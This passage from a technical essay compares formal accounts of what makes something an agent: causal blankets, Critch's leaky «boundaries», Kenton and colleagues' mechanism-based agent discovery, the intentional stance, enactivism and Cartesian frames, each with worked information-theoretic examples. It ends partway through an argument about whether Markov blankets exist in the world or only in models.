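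For the two-bit agent, the active part transfers about 0.53 bits to the lamp, and the sensory part transfers about 0.47 bits to the agent. The sensory transfer would be a full bit, but the agent's past includes the earlier value of P, which already makes the lamp's state fairly predictable. The total is Φ = 1 bit and the remainder is zero, so the loop between agent and lamp accounts for all of Φ.

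In a contrasting case, two coins land at random at every step, but they either always match or always differ, with the two cases equally likely. Neither coin's past helps predict how the other will land, so both transfers are zero and the causal blanket is empty. The empty blanket suggests that the coins are unrelated, even though anyone who has seen both of them once knows from then on whether they will match. Φ is again 1 bit, and this time all of it is remainder.

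A large remainder thus means that a perception-action loop describes the two sides poorly. Their next states are coordinated in a way that we can't express as one side influencing the other, so we would do better to treat them as a single system.

This helps to rule out divisions that a loop describes badly, but a small remainder is weak evidence that a division is a good one. The rock and the air may well have a small remainder too. In the Game of Life, the state of the whole grid fixes the next state of every cell, so the first term of R is zero however we divide the grid. The remainder is then never positive, whether we separate a glider from its surroundings or pick out a random scatter of cells. The same is true in any world where independent noise acts on each side. We need something other than the remainder to explain why one division that a loop describes well is an agent and another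 is a rock.

### What the construction leaves open

Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that their theory works in discrete time steps, whereas Friston's equations are continuous. They also acknowledge that they do not connect causal blankets with inference, so the theory gives no grounds for reading the states behind a causal blanket as beliefs about the world outside.

The remaining limit is that a causal blanket, despite its name, may not show the effects of an intervention if some variables are hidden. Suppose the outside consists of a barometer and the inside of a leaky tent, with the weather left out of the description. A falling barometer predicts a wet tent, so its reading belongs to the sensory part. But pushing the needle down by hand would not make the tent wet. Shalizi and Crutchfield acknowledge this feature of causal states. *Computational Mechanics* presents them as a "purely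 phenomenological statement of causality", based only on which events follow which.

A similar problem can arise even with nothing hidden. Imagine one device that stores the value of the permanent coin and another that reads the coin again at every step. If nobody touches the coin, the two devices behave identically and have the same causal blanket. Turning the coin over would change the second device but not the first. An observer who only watches therefore can't distinguish memory from continuing perception when what is remembered never changes.

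Rosas also took part in later work that applies causal states to a related question, namely what a "world model" is a model of. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish three answers:

- A model of the environment predicts observations for any sequence of actions.
- A model of the agent predicts actions for any sequence of observations.
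- A joint model predicts what the two will in fact do together.

Each groups the same pasts differently, and in general the joint model is not a simple combination of the two sides' models.

In one example from Baltieri and colleagues, the environment has a single hidden bit. The action "reset" gives the bit a new random value, and "hold" leaves it unchanged. After each action the agent receives a noisy reading of the bit. The longer a run of holds, the more different probabilities the accumulated readings can give for the bit, so a model that must handle every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states. But if a controller connected to this environment never holds more than twice before it resets, few readings accumulate, and five states are enough to predict how the environment behaves under this controller. A sixth state covers any action the controller would not take at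 that point, such as a hold when a reset is due. They prove that one can always derive such a restricted model from the joint model.

Causal blankets similarly depend on the actual pairing, since we compute them from pasts that the two sides produce together. If an agent never opens a certain door, what lies behind it never affects the agent and is missing from the sensory part, however much it would matter if the agent did open the door.

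## Critch's boundaries: leaky borders kept up by decisions

Every division of the world has a causal blanket, so having one doesn't distinguish a cell from the left half of a bucket of water. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch proposed a definition that a division can fail. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, defines a living system by four properties:

1. It is a part of the world.
2. It has a boundary that approximately separates its inside from the rest of the world, in the sense that neither has much direct causal influence on the other.
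3. The boundary has active features, which direct influence outward, and passive features, which direct it inward.
4. The inside and the boundary together carry out a decision-making process that perpetuates all four properties.

The examples in *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders. Critch writes about living systems rather than agents to include things like a country whose government is internally divided.

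### A world in four variables

Critch represents the world as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. Each state is a complete description of the world, with no detail left out. (Critch knowingly ignores relativity and quantum mechanics.) The state then splits into four variables:

- V, the internal states, which Critch calls the viscera
- A, the active states
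- P, the sensory states, which Critch calls the passive boundary
- E, the external states

The split must match each state of the world to exactly one combination of values for V, A, P and E, and each combination to exactly one state. This is a strong requirement. For example, V must have a value in every possible state, including those in which the organism is dead.

The variables can be any features of the world, not just regions of space. Scott Garrabrant, whose Cartesian frames are a related way of dividing an agent from its world, wanted a separate word for non-spatial cases. *Boundaries vs Frames* (Garrabrant, 2022) uses "boundary" for a division of the world's objects and "frame" for a division of its possible states into independent features. Critch replied that "boundary" should cover both. The separation between two social groups is hard to express in terms of particles but may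 still be a Markov blanket among more abstract variables. Garrabrant agreed.

Critch and Garrabrant had more trouble with the line between active and sensory states. Critch counts a feature of the boundary as active if the inside mainly controls it, and as sensory if the outside does. Garrabrant suggested instead taking the smallest part of the boundary that contains all the information flowing out, and the smallest part that contains all the information flowing in, even if the two overlap. This is similar to a causal blanket. Critch defended his division and proposed using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among joint contributors, to determine which side has the larger share of the control. Garrabrant accepted that a definition could classify every feature, but doubted that the resulting categories would be natural, because both sides, or neither, may seem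 to control a feature. For example, a feature with shares of 51% and 49% is not clearly an input or an output.

With a perfect boundary, there would be no arrows from E to V, E to A, V to E or V to P between one time step and the next. The same four arrows are missing from the table for the bacterium. Critch expects real boundaries to leak, so the definition includes a measure of the leaks.

### Infiltration and exfiltration

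*Infiltration* is the information that the next internal and active states carry about the present outside, for somebody who already knows the present internal, active and sensory states. *Exfiltration* is its mirror image. With a prime for the next step,

Infil = MI(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

Exfil = MI(P′, E′; V | A, P, E)

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a summary of Critch's idea, gives two examples of leaks across a person's boundary. A virus in the air can affect a person without passing through anything they control, and a person's brain waves spread into the surroundings without the person choosing to express anything.

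Here is a small case with numbers. The inside is a single bit, and there are no active states. At each step the inside copies the sensor with probability 0.9, and otherwise copies the outside world directly. The sensor and the outside are independent fair coins. When they agree, the next internal bit is certain. When they differ, the internal bit follows the outside with probability 0.1. Somebody who sees only the sensor therefore expects the next internal bit to differ from it with probability 0.05. If h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event of probability p, then

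Infil = h(0.05) − ½ h(0.1) ≈ 0.286 − 0.234 ≈ 0.05 bits per step.

For comparison, the next internal bit carries about 0.71 bits about the sensor, roughly fourteen times as much.

These values are for one step. Critch leaves open whether to combine them across steps by taking the average or the maximum. The choice can matter a lot, because a single puncture hardly changes the average over a lifetime but may well set the maximum.

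Infiltration handles memory, which was a problem for the ordinary blanket condition. With the permanent coin, the sensor no longer shows the coin, but the inside has a record of it. Infiltration concerns only the *next* internal state, which the present record already determines, so infiltration is zero. It is also zero for the coin that is sometimes tossed again, as long as the inside copies the sensor one step later. If the inside copied the sensor within the same step, knowing the coin would help predict what the inside was about to store, and infiltration would be positive although nothing had bypassed the sensor. The length of a time step therefore determines whether there appears to be a leak here, although Critch doubted that it was crucial.

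Critch says that a perfect information boundary exists when infiltration and exfiltration are both zero. That is too generous. Take the two random coins from the discussion of causal blankets, which either always match or always differ, and put one inside and the other outside, with nothing in between. Both measures are zero, although the coins are coordinated. To detect this we need a third quantity,

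MI(V′, A′; P′, E′ | V, A, P, E),

which is 1 bit for the coins. It does the job that the remainder did for causal blankets.

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) used a measure much like infiltration before Critch did, in *The Information Theory of Individuality*. They wanted a procedure that could pick out living individuals from measurements alone, even on another planet where we wouldn't know what kind of life to expect. In their account, individuality comes in degrees and individuals can contain other individuals. They measure the environment's contribution to a system S as MI(S′; E | S), which is infiltration without a separate sensory variable, so everything the system perceives counts as an inflow. Because Critch separates out sensory states, an organism can perceive a great deal and still have no infiltration.

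### A rule that has to stay accurate

The fourth property concerns decisions. Critch defines a *decision rule* as any function that takes the present internal, active and sensory states and returns probabilities for the next internal and active states. The definition specifies only inputs and outputs, so the rule might update beliefs by Bayes' theorem and choose an action that is roughly best by some standard, or it might be much cruder.

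A rule's predictions don't use the state of the outside, so they will be somewhat wrong if the real system's next internal and active states depend on it directly. The *description error* measures how inaccurate the predictions are. Critch suggests using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the rule's, but any measure will do if it is zero exactly when the two agree. The error measures how well the rule describes the system, not how good the system's decisions are, so a rule that accurately describes a moth circling a lamp has a low error even if circling is bad for the moth.

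If the error is zero at every step, infiltration must be zero too. The true probabilities then equal the rule's, which don't depend on the outside, so learning the state of the outside cannot improve a prediction of the next internal and active states.

With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the connection is even closer, because infiltration equals the average error of the best possible rule that doesn't use the state of the outside. Knowing that state would remove exactly this error. For the leaky bit, the best rule gives a probability of 0.95 that the inside will copy the sensor, and its average error is 0.052 bits. A rule that gives 0.9 has an average error of 0.076 bits, of which 0.052 come from the leak and 0.024 from the choice of rule.

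Critch then requires a rule whose error stays small over a whole interval of time. This is how self-preservation enters the definition. Suppose the leaky bit belongs to an organism that can either mend its membrane or neglect it. It neglects it, the membrane tears, and from then on the inside copies the outside at every step. The rule still gives a probability of 0.95 that the inside will copy the sensor. Half the time the sensor and the outside agree and the rule does well, but in the other half it is badly wrong, and its average error is

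½ log₂(1 / 0.95) + ½ log₂(1 / 0.05) ≈ 2.2 bits per step,

over forty times what it was. A rule that leads to choices like this cannot describe the system well for long. So if a rule does fit over a long interval, the choices it describes must have been good enough to keep the boundary in place.

Critch acknowledges that this is somewhat circular, since the system has to keep itself going as the kind of decision-maker that keeps itself going. The circularity is harmless because, given a rule and an interval, the error is a definite number, and we can check whether it is small. Critch also argues that we should expect such systems, because those that decide in favour of their own continuation tend to last and so become more common.

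The outside also has a rule, the *situation rule*, which predicts the next sensory and external states without using the internal state. It fits well only if exfiltration is low and the environment doesn't undermine the pattern. Critch suggests that this could define what it means for an organism to have a niche. An organism survives when neither rule does too much damage to its own future accuracy or the other's. This makes the two sides symmetrical, as they are for Markov blankets and causal blankets. Swapping the sides turns infiltration into exfiltration and the decision rule into the situation rule, so the mathematics doesn't identify which side is alive.

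Critch's formal conditions are also weaker than the word "decision" suggests, because a rock seems to meet them. "Stay as you are" counts as a decision rule. It describes a rock very well for thousands of years, and the rock stays in one piece as long as the rule holds. However, all of Critch's examples are living things or things that living things maintain.

### Opening a boundary

Organisms sometimes open their boundaries on purpose. Critch imagines two single-celled paramecia, Alex and Bailey. Alex opens up to exchange DNA with Bailey. If Alex lets Bailey's decision rule keep working, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, the DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. Forcing the DNA in would be a violation.

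Infiltration alone isn't enough to draw this distinction, because the DNA gets in either way. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* drops the distinction and defines a violation only as infiltration across a person's Markov blanket. By that standard, a surgeon violates the boundary of a patient who has asked for the operation. The standard also misses harm that arrives through the senses, such as a spoken lie, which involves no infiltration because the ear is the proper channel. One commenter on the post made the same point about attacks on a mind, saying that it doesn't help very much to know that they can come only through the expected channels.

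Critch's version handles the surgeon example better, but even a welcome crossing raises the description error. While Bailey is open, Alex's DNA directly affects what is inside Bailey, so no rule that ignores the outside can fully predict the result. The definition still works if we average the error over a long life, but not if we strictly limit its maximum. Critch also gives no formula for when a crossing accords with a rule, and anyone who wants boundaries to be things that others should respect will need one.

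### Where Critch parts from Friston

Critch found Friston's writings "somewhat inscrutable" on what counts as a decision, an inference or an action, and built the definition from Pearl's causal graphs instead. After finishing a second draft, Critch came across a 2022 book by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston that divides the world in almost the same way. Critch disagrees with the book about what happens behind the boundary. It treats an organism as something that minimises free energy, which Critch calls a crucial mistake, for three reasons.

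Critch's first reason is that many organisms *satisfice*, meaning that they settle for what is good enough instead of looking for the best. Friston's equations can describe this too. An animal that accepts any body temperature between 36 and 38 °C can have a steady state in which all those temperatures are common, and the equations can describe it just as they describe an animal with a single ideal temperature. Critch's second reason is that minimising energy overlooks how organisms can bargain with each other to conserve energy and spend it on other goals. But this concerns physical energy, whereas the free energy in Friston's theory is a statistical quantity.

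The third, more fundamental reason is that Critch thinks organisms exist because they tend to perpetuate their functioning as decision-makers, not because they minimise surprise. An organism can keep functioning as a decision-maker without minimising surprise. For example, a bird that a storm carries to an unfamiliar island may meet one improbable situation after another, while the rule by which it chooses food and shelter stays as accurate as ever.

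Critch's approach also needs fewer assumptions. It doesn't require a steady state or interpret the inside as having beliefs about the outside. But it implies less about the inside. Friston starts from a steady state and a blanket and tries to derive what the inside of a thing must look like, whereas Critch's definition allows almost any contents that maintain the boundary.

### Does infiltration measure influence?

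Critch's second property is about *causal* separation, but infiltration is a statistical quantity. Its value depends on a probability distribution over whole histories of the world, so it can change with that distribution even if the laws of the world stay the same.

Suppose a Game of Life grid is empty except for a glider, and we know exactly where the glider starts. Every later state is then certain, so no variable can carry information about any other. Infiltration and exfiltration are therefore both zero however we divide the grid, even if the dividing line cuts the glider in half. We can avoid this result by scattering random debris in the glider's path, but then we have to choose how much debris to add and what kind.

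A defender of Critch can reply that the variables describe the whole world, so the world's true distribution over histories already includes every natural disturbance. For our universe, there may be a distribution that everyone should accept. But Critch computes the distribution from the laws and the probabilities of the starting states. In a deterministic world like the Game of Life, the laws do not determine those probabilities.

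The alternative is to test a boundary by intervening: changing something outside while holding the boundary fixed, and checking whether the inside responds. *unsupervised agent discovery* (2025), a post about finding agents in data, remarks that people already identify agents in a similar way, by prodding things to see if they evade.

Interventions can expose leaks that infiltration misses. If the sensor in the leaky-bit example always showed the true state of the outside, infiltration would be zero, even if the inside still copied the outside directly one time in ten. The copied value would always match the sensor, so the outside would give no further information about the inside to someone who knew the sensor's value. But flipping the outside bit while holding the sensor fixed would still change the internal bit one time in ten, because the leak is as large as before.

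Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, use a similar case to show that conditional mutual information can be zero while a strong influence remains. To measure the strength of an arrow in a causal graph, they cut it and replace its input with random values that have the same probabilities as the original source but are independent of everything else. The strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities before and after the cut. They prove that conditional mutual information is never larger than this strength, and that the two are equal when the causes are independent. In the first version of the leaky bit, the sensor and the outside were independent, so the direct arrow has a strength of 0.05 bits, the same as the infiltration. With the perfect sensor, cutting the arrow lowers the probability that the inside matches the sensor from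 1 to 0.95, which gives a strength of log₂(1 / 0.95) ≈ 0.07 bits, even though infiltration was zero.

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, describe an error in the opposite direction. To apply their argument to Critch's measure, suppose the sensor and the outside are again independent fair coins, and the next internal bit records whether they agree. Infiltration is 1 bit, because the internal bit reveals the outside exactly to somebody who knows the sensor. But it also reveals the sensor exactly to somebody who knows the outside, so we could just as well credit the whole bit to the sensor. On its own, the internal bit reveals nothing about either. The information comes from the two together, so it is misleading to say that one bit flowed in from outside. James and colleagues explain that both kinds of error arise because conditioning on one cause removes the information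 that both causes provide and adds the information that only their combination provides. They suspect that measures based on interventions have similar trouble.

Both problems count against the claim that low infiltration shows causal separation, and the perfect sensor case is enough to refute it. Infiltration still measures how well a rule can predict the inside without using the outside as input.

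Even with interventions, somebody has to choose which inputs to count. The random values that Janzing and colleagues feed into a cut wire have the same probabilities as the original source, so if the outside never varies, the strength of the arrow is again zero. They also discuss *channel capacity*, the most information that could get through for any pattern of inputs. For the leaky bit with the sensor held fixed, it is about 0.055 bits, whatever the outside usually does. They prefer not to use it, partly because it gives weight to inputs that rarely or never occur. This is a serious drawback for organisms, because a cell that thrives in every pond will burst in boiling water, and if every conceivable outside counts, no living thing has much of a boundary. Somebody therefore has to decide which disturbances a boundary must withstand. A reasonable choice is the ones that the surroundings can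 actually produce, but then whether a thing has a boundary depends partly on where it lives.

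## Views that define agents without a statistical boundary

A rock has a causal blanket and seems to pass Critch's test, so a lasting boundary is not enough to make something an agent. Four other accounts leave out the boundary and define an agent by how it would adapt, by whether we can interpret it as having beliefs and goals, by whether it makes its own parts, or by the options open to it.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

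Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

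Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can step left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of ending up on the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and stepping left with probability 0.3.

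An ordinary causal graph of this example has three nodes: the mouse's step, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a second node for each variable, its *mechanism*, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the position is how slippery the ice is, for getting the cheese it is how often the cheese is on the right, and for the step it is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter can change an ordinary variable by pushing the mouse to the left once, or change a mechanism by putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten for long enough that the mouse can learn about it.

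An experimenter can now look for arrows between mechanisms. If the cheese is usually on the left, an informed mouse starts to step left, so there is an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the decision rule. There is also an arrow from the ice's mechanism, because if the ice carries the mouse to the wrong side three times out of four, the best way to reach the right-hand square is to step left.

A further test separates goals from means. If the experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the graph, so the mouse must respond to changes in the cheese's mechanism because it wants the cheese itself. That response stops if the step no longer affects the position, so the mouse was responding because of what its step could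 achieve. The step is therefore a decision, and getting the cheese is its goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents know about every change to a mechanism and respond optimally.

Whether a thermostat is an agent depends on how much we include in the system. If somebody replaced the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the replacement would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues conclude that when a program is trained by rewarding successful actions, the training process is generally an agent, but the finished program is not if it no longer learns. They think simple agents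 often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever created them.

What counts as a decision or a goal can also change with the choice of variables. Kenton and colleagues describe a graph with three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its reading is correct. With all three included, the blueprint is a decision and a correct reading is its goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the blueprint is left out, or the goal if the reading is left out instead. This is fairly harmless, because each description is a reasonable summary of what the designer did.

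The division into mechanisms and ordinary variables causes more trouble, because it can change whether something is an agent. For example, a finished program could steer a robot across the icy floor with code that never changes. In each run it tries both directions many times, then keeps to the one that brought more cheese. If we treat every step as an ordinary variable, the mechanism is the fixed rule that determines the next step from past results, so the program isn't an agent. If we instead treat the trial period as part of what sets the mechanism, the decision rule is whatever the program settles on. That depends on the ice and the cheese, so the program is an agent. Kenton and colleagues use the second kind of description for a program that learns by repeatedly choosing an option and receiving a reward, but their definition doesn't rule out the first kind.

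### Agents as systems that we can interpret as having goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting what something will do. In the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's parts. In the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. On this view, a system is an agent if we can predict its behavior well using the intentional stance.

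Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Newton's physics explains why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't. A mechanical description of a program that plays Go is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "turn on the heating when it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple.

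They turned this comparison into a calculation. A "device" maps inputs directly to outputs, while an "agent" chooses its outputs to achieve a goal. Each hypothesis covers many possible rules or goals, and its probability of producing the observed behaviour is a weighted average over them. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, then

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

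Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in the cell ahead, which allows about 280 trillion different rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. The probabilities they report give these odds:

| Path | More likely | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | device | over 200 million to 1 |
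| Straight to a balloon | agent | over 900 to 1 |
| 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | device | about 12 to 1 |

The detour still counts as the work of an agent because that balloon is so hard to reach that a simple reactive rule would probably fail.

Another path led toward one balloon and then turned toward a different one. When Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent keeps the same goal throughout, the odds were about a trillion to one in favour of a device. When they allowed occasional changes of goal, the odds were about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent. So the same path can be attributed to a device or an agent depending on which goals the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and includes the observer's background knowledge. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*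 (2024) points out that they tested the method only in small grids like this one.

Kenton and colleagues object that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it might count the rock in the pipe as an agent. This seems unlikely, since "stay put" is about as short as a device's rule can be. The objection is stronger against a complicated mechanism that produces good results by accident. Kenton and colleagues also point out that if a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, a description of its goal can't be shorter than a description of the choice.

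Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use a different criterion. They ask whether a system's physical states are consistent with its having beliefs and a goal, regardless of whether this helps with prediction. They extend earlier work by Virgo, Biehl and Simon McGregor that covered beliefs but not goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the world has a hidden state, the actor receives only imperfect signals of it, and each action brings a reward or a cost. An interpretation matches each internal state of the system with a belief about the hidden state, and it has to meet two conditions:

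- When an input arrives, the system must move to an internal state whose belief follows from the old belief by Bayes' theorem.
- The system's output must be the best action for its current belief.

Biehl and Virgo give an example whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1. They interpret the number as the probability that a hidden variable has the first of two values. Below 0.1188 the machine outputs action 1, and otherwise action 2. Suppose the number is 0. Action 1 then leaves the hidden variable equally likely to have either value, and the next input is "1" with probability 0.2 if it has the first value and 0.6 if it has the second. If the input is "1", Bayes' theorem gives

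(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25,

and the machine does move to 0.25. The actions also keep expected long-run costs as low as possible, so we can interpret the machine as an agent solving this problem.

The hidden variable need not exist outside the interpretation. Biehl and Virgo require an agent's beliefs to be consistent but not true, so the agent can reason well from a completely wrong model of its surroundings. In the free energy principle, the beliefs usually come from the statistics of the actual external states, which makes it harder to describe an agent whose whole model is wrong.

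But it is easy to interpret a system as having beliefs. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) summarises a theorem from *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), which states that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an outside observer can interpret it as having beliefs that it updates as signals arrive. If the theorem applies to every working thermostat, having beliefs in this sense isn't a demanding condition.

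McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove an even more permissive result. They interpret a system by imagining an environment for it and an event that counts as success. They show that any deterministic behaviour is the only optimal behaviour in some imagined environment, such as one where the system loses all chance of success as soon as it does anything else. A rock, for instance, can be interpreted as lying still because it believes that moving would make success impossible. So if being an agent only requires behaviour that is optimal for some goal and some beliefs, every deterministic system is an agent.

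McGregor and colleagues say they have no way yet to rank interpretations, and suspect that the answer involves limits on memory and other resources. Orseau and colleagues' method can reject the rock's strange belief, because the goal "do exactly this, or fail" takes at least as many words to spell out as the behaviour itself. However, this depends on how the observer measures simplicity. An observer with unlimited computing power could describe any agent as a device that contains a planning program, which adds a fixed amount to the description's length. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest also penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute.

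It can also be hard to tell beliefs from goals. McGregor and colleagues describe a system that needs to succeed at least once and can't tell whether its first attempt worked. Suppose the first attempt had a 0.9 probability of working. Action A would bring a second success if the first attempt worked, and action B would bring a first success if it failed. The system should choose B, since a second success adds nothing. But an observer who thinks the system only wants to succeed on the second attempt would conclude that it believes the first attempt failed, although it probably worked.

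### Agents as systems that make themselves

*Enactivists* hold that minds depend on the activity of living bodies, and that an agent makes and remakes its own parts and borders. A cell's enzymes help to build its membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes together so they can keep working. *A Matter of Time* credits enactivists such as Thompson and Di Paolo with recognising that meaning arises from within a self-producing organisation. Sugar, for example, is food for a bacterium because of what the bacterium has to do to stay alive.

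This account's main advantage is that it explains where goals come from. An observer could attribute a goal to a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat or a cell, because each can maintain a stable pattern. But a thermostat's target comes from the people who built it or use it. A cell's processes help maintain the organisation that makes them possible, so things can go well or badly for the cell regardless of what anyone else wants.

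*A Matter of Time* distinguishes four conditions that people often confuse:

- *Autonomy*: the system regenerates the structures its processes depend on, while taking in matter and energy from outside.
- *Goal-directedness*: its activity favours the conditions it needs to survive.
- *Agency*: it anticipates, adjusting how it interacts with its surroundings in light of possible futures.
- *Open-endedness*: it can rebuild its ways of measuring and acting, and even the standards for what counts as surviving.

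A system can therefore make itself without yet being an agent. In the paper, López-Díaz and Gershenson model self-production with diagrams that show which parts of a system fabricate and assemble which others. They remove relations from a diagram to get weaker kinds of organisation. They also add time to the diagrams, because enzymes, membranes and other structures wear out and need replacing at different rates. A snapshot of a cell could show every part in place without showing whether the cell can replace any of them.

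Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, uses this turnover to argue against Friston's definition of a thing. Living systems, unlike machines, continually destroy and regenerate their boundaries. Nave concludes that stable Markov blankets are not a feature of organisms, or of any model that captures what organisms need to exist. Turnover alone doesn't establish this, because a blanket consists of variables, and the number of open channels in a membrane can remain the same variable while every molecule in the membrane is replaced. Nave's conclusion also requires that regeneration change which variables separate the inside from the outside.

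The account is harder to test than the previous two. López-Díaz and Gershenson themselves say that enactivists have been weaker on formal detail and don't always specify what internal organisation a system needs to anticipate. Their own diagrams are more precise, but show only a possible organisation. To find out whether a particular organism is organised that way, researchers would have to interfere with its parts and measure how they recover.

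### Agents as sets of options

Garrabrant, in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, complains that traditional models of agency take the agent and its environment as given, with a simple and stable relation of inputs and outputs between them. A Cartesian frame is a way of dividing the world into the two, and the same world can have many frames. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define one by a set of acts, a set of states the environment can be in, and a function that gives the outcome of each combination. One of their examples is a driver choosing a road, where the numbers show how much the driver likes each outcome:

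| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The table contains nothing about the driver's body. The agent is simply whatever selects the row.

This makes it easy to describe agents within agents. If the driver commits to avoiding the country road, the driver with the two remaining options is a *subagent* of the driver with all three. A member of a team is also a subagent. If a driver and a navigator jointly determine the route, we can treat the pair as one agent whose acts are combinations of their choices, or we can treat the driver as the agent and the navigator's choices as part of the environment. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that we can get from any agent to any of its subagents by first ruling out some of its options and then moving some of the remaining choices into the environment.

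Frames also don't have to follow divisions in space, because they split a world's possible states rather than its objects. A world of two coins, for example, has four possible states. Dividing the objects puts one coin inside and the other outside. We can also describe each state by whether the first coin shows heads and whether the two coins match. Each of the four combinations picks out exactly one state, so this split is legitimate even though "the coins match" isn't located in either coin. *Boundaries vs Frames* notes that every division of objects gives a split of the possible states, but some splits of the states don't correspond to any division of objects.

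Garrabrant wants this extra generality to cover genes, memes and algorithms, which have no single location. It also helps when an organism's environment contains a prediction of it. For example, if a computer elsewhere accurately simulates a person's decision, a boundary around that person's body leaves out the simulation's output, which varies with the decision.

The weakness of frames is that they don't identify which things are agents. Any table of this form is a frame, and swapping its rows and columns gives another frame in which the weather is the agent and the driver is the environment. Frames also leave out probabilities, so they can't yet express the claim that an agent maximises its expected utility. One commenter on *Boundaries vs Frames* suggested that frames are meant to provide a general language for agent foundations, while Critch wants a condition that helps identify when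 an agent is present. On this view, the language should be able to describe a world in thermal equilibrium, even though a theory of agents shouldn't apply to it.

### What each account would need a boundary for

The formal versions of the intentional stance need a boundary before they can be applied. Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system" with inputs and outputs. Biehl and Virgo say that a candidate system may first have to be extracted from the rest of the universe, perhaps by finding its boundary. That boundary also has to be fairly good, because the next state of one of their machines depends only on its present state and its input. If the input is the sensory state, infiltration in Critch's sense has to be zero, so an organism with some infiltration fits their definition only approximately.

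Kenton and colleagues can identify decisions without a statistical boundary, but a boundary could help them count agents. They group decisions into agents by the goals the decisions serve, so their procedure mistakenly treats a human and a robot that share a goal as one agent. A boundary around each could separate them. It could also settle whether "the thermostat" includes its designers, although someone would still have to justify where the boundary is drawn.

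Enactivists hold that an agent produces its own border, so they don't need a statistical boundary to explain why the agent exists. They do need a way to tell an agent's parts from its other products. A spider makes both its skin and its web, and both help keep it alive. Screening off might help distinguish them, but blankets nest, so there may be one around the spider and another around the spider with its web.

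Cartesian frames require something like a boundary, since every act has to be possible in combination with every state of the environment. Garrabrant extends this to "thick" frames, in which the inside and the outside overlap. For example, three coins might lie in a row, with the middle one belonging to both sides. The two sides must agree about the middle coin, but once we know how it landed, any state of the first coin is compatible with any state of the last. This is close to the condition for a Markov blanket, except that it concerns possibility rather than probability. A physical boundary could be a reason to prefer one frame to another, because it helps keep the inside and the outside independent in the way the frame assumes.

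## Whether the boundary is in the world or in the model

A boundary can justify one description of an agent over another only if the boundary doesn't itself come from the description. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that Markov blankets do come from the description. On a map, they point out, mountains and rivers stand for things in the landscape, but contour lines exist only on the map. They argue that Pearl's Markov blankets are like contour lines, and that Friston and others have come to treat them like rivers, as things that exist in the world.

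They therefore use two names. A *Pearl blanket* is Pearl's original concept, a feature of a model that shows which variables its user can ignore. A *Friston blanket* is supposed to be a border in nature, such as the edge of an organism, which exists whether or not anybody models it.

Their example of a Pearl blanket involves a burglar alarm. A neighbour, John, has promised to phone the owner if he hears it, but he has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it is silent. To estimate whether John will phone, we need to know only whether the alarm is ringing and how bad his tinnitus is. Knowing whether a burglar, a cat or a power surge set off the alarm would not improve the estimate. The alarm and the tinnitus are therefore the blanket of John's call, though we wouldn't call them its boundary.

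The argument against reading an agent's edge off a blanket has four premises:

1. A set of variables is a Markov blanket only relative to a list of variables and the dependencies among them.
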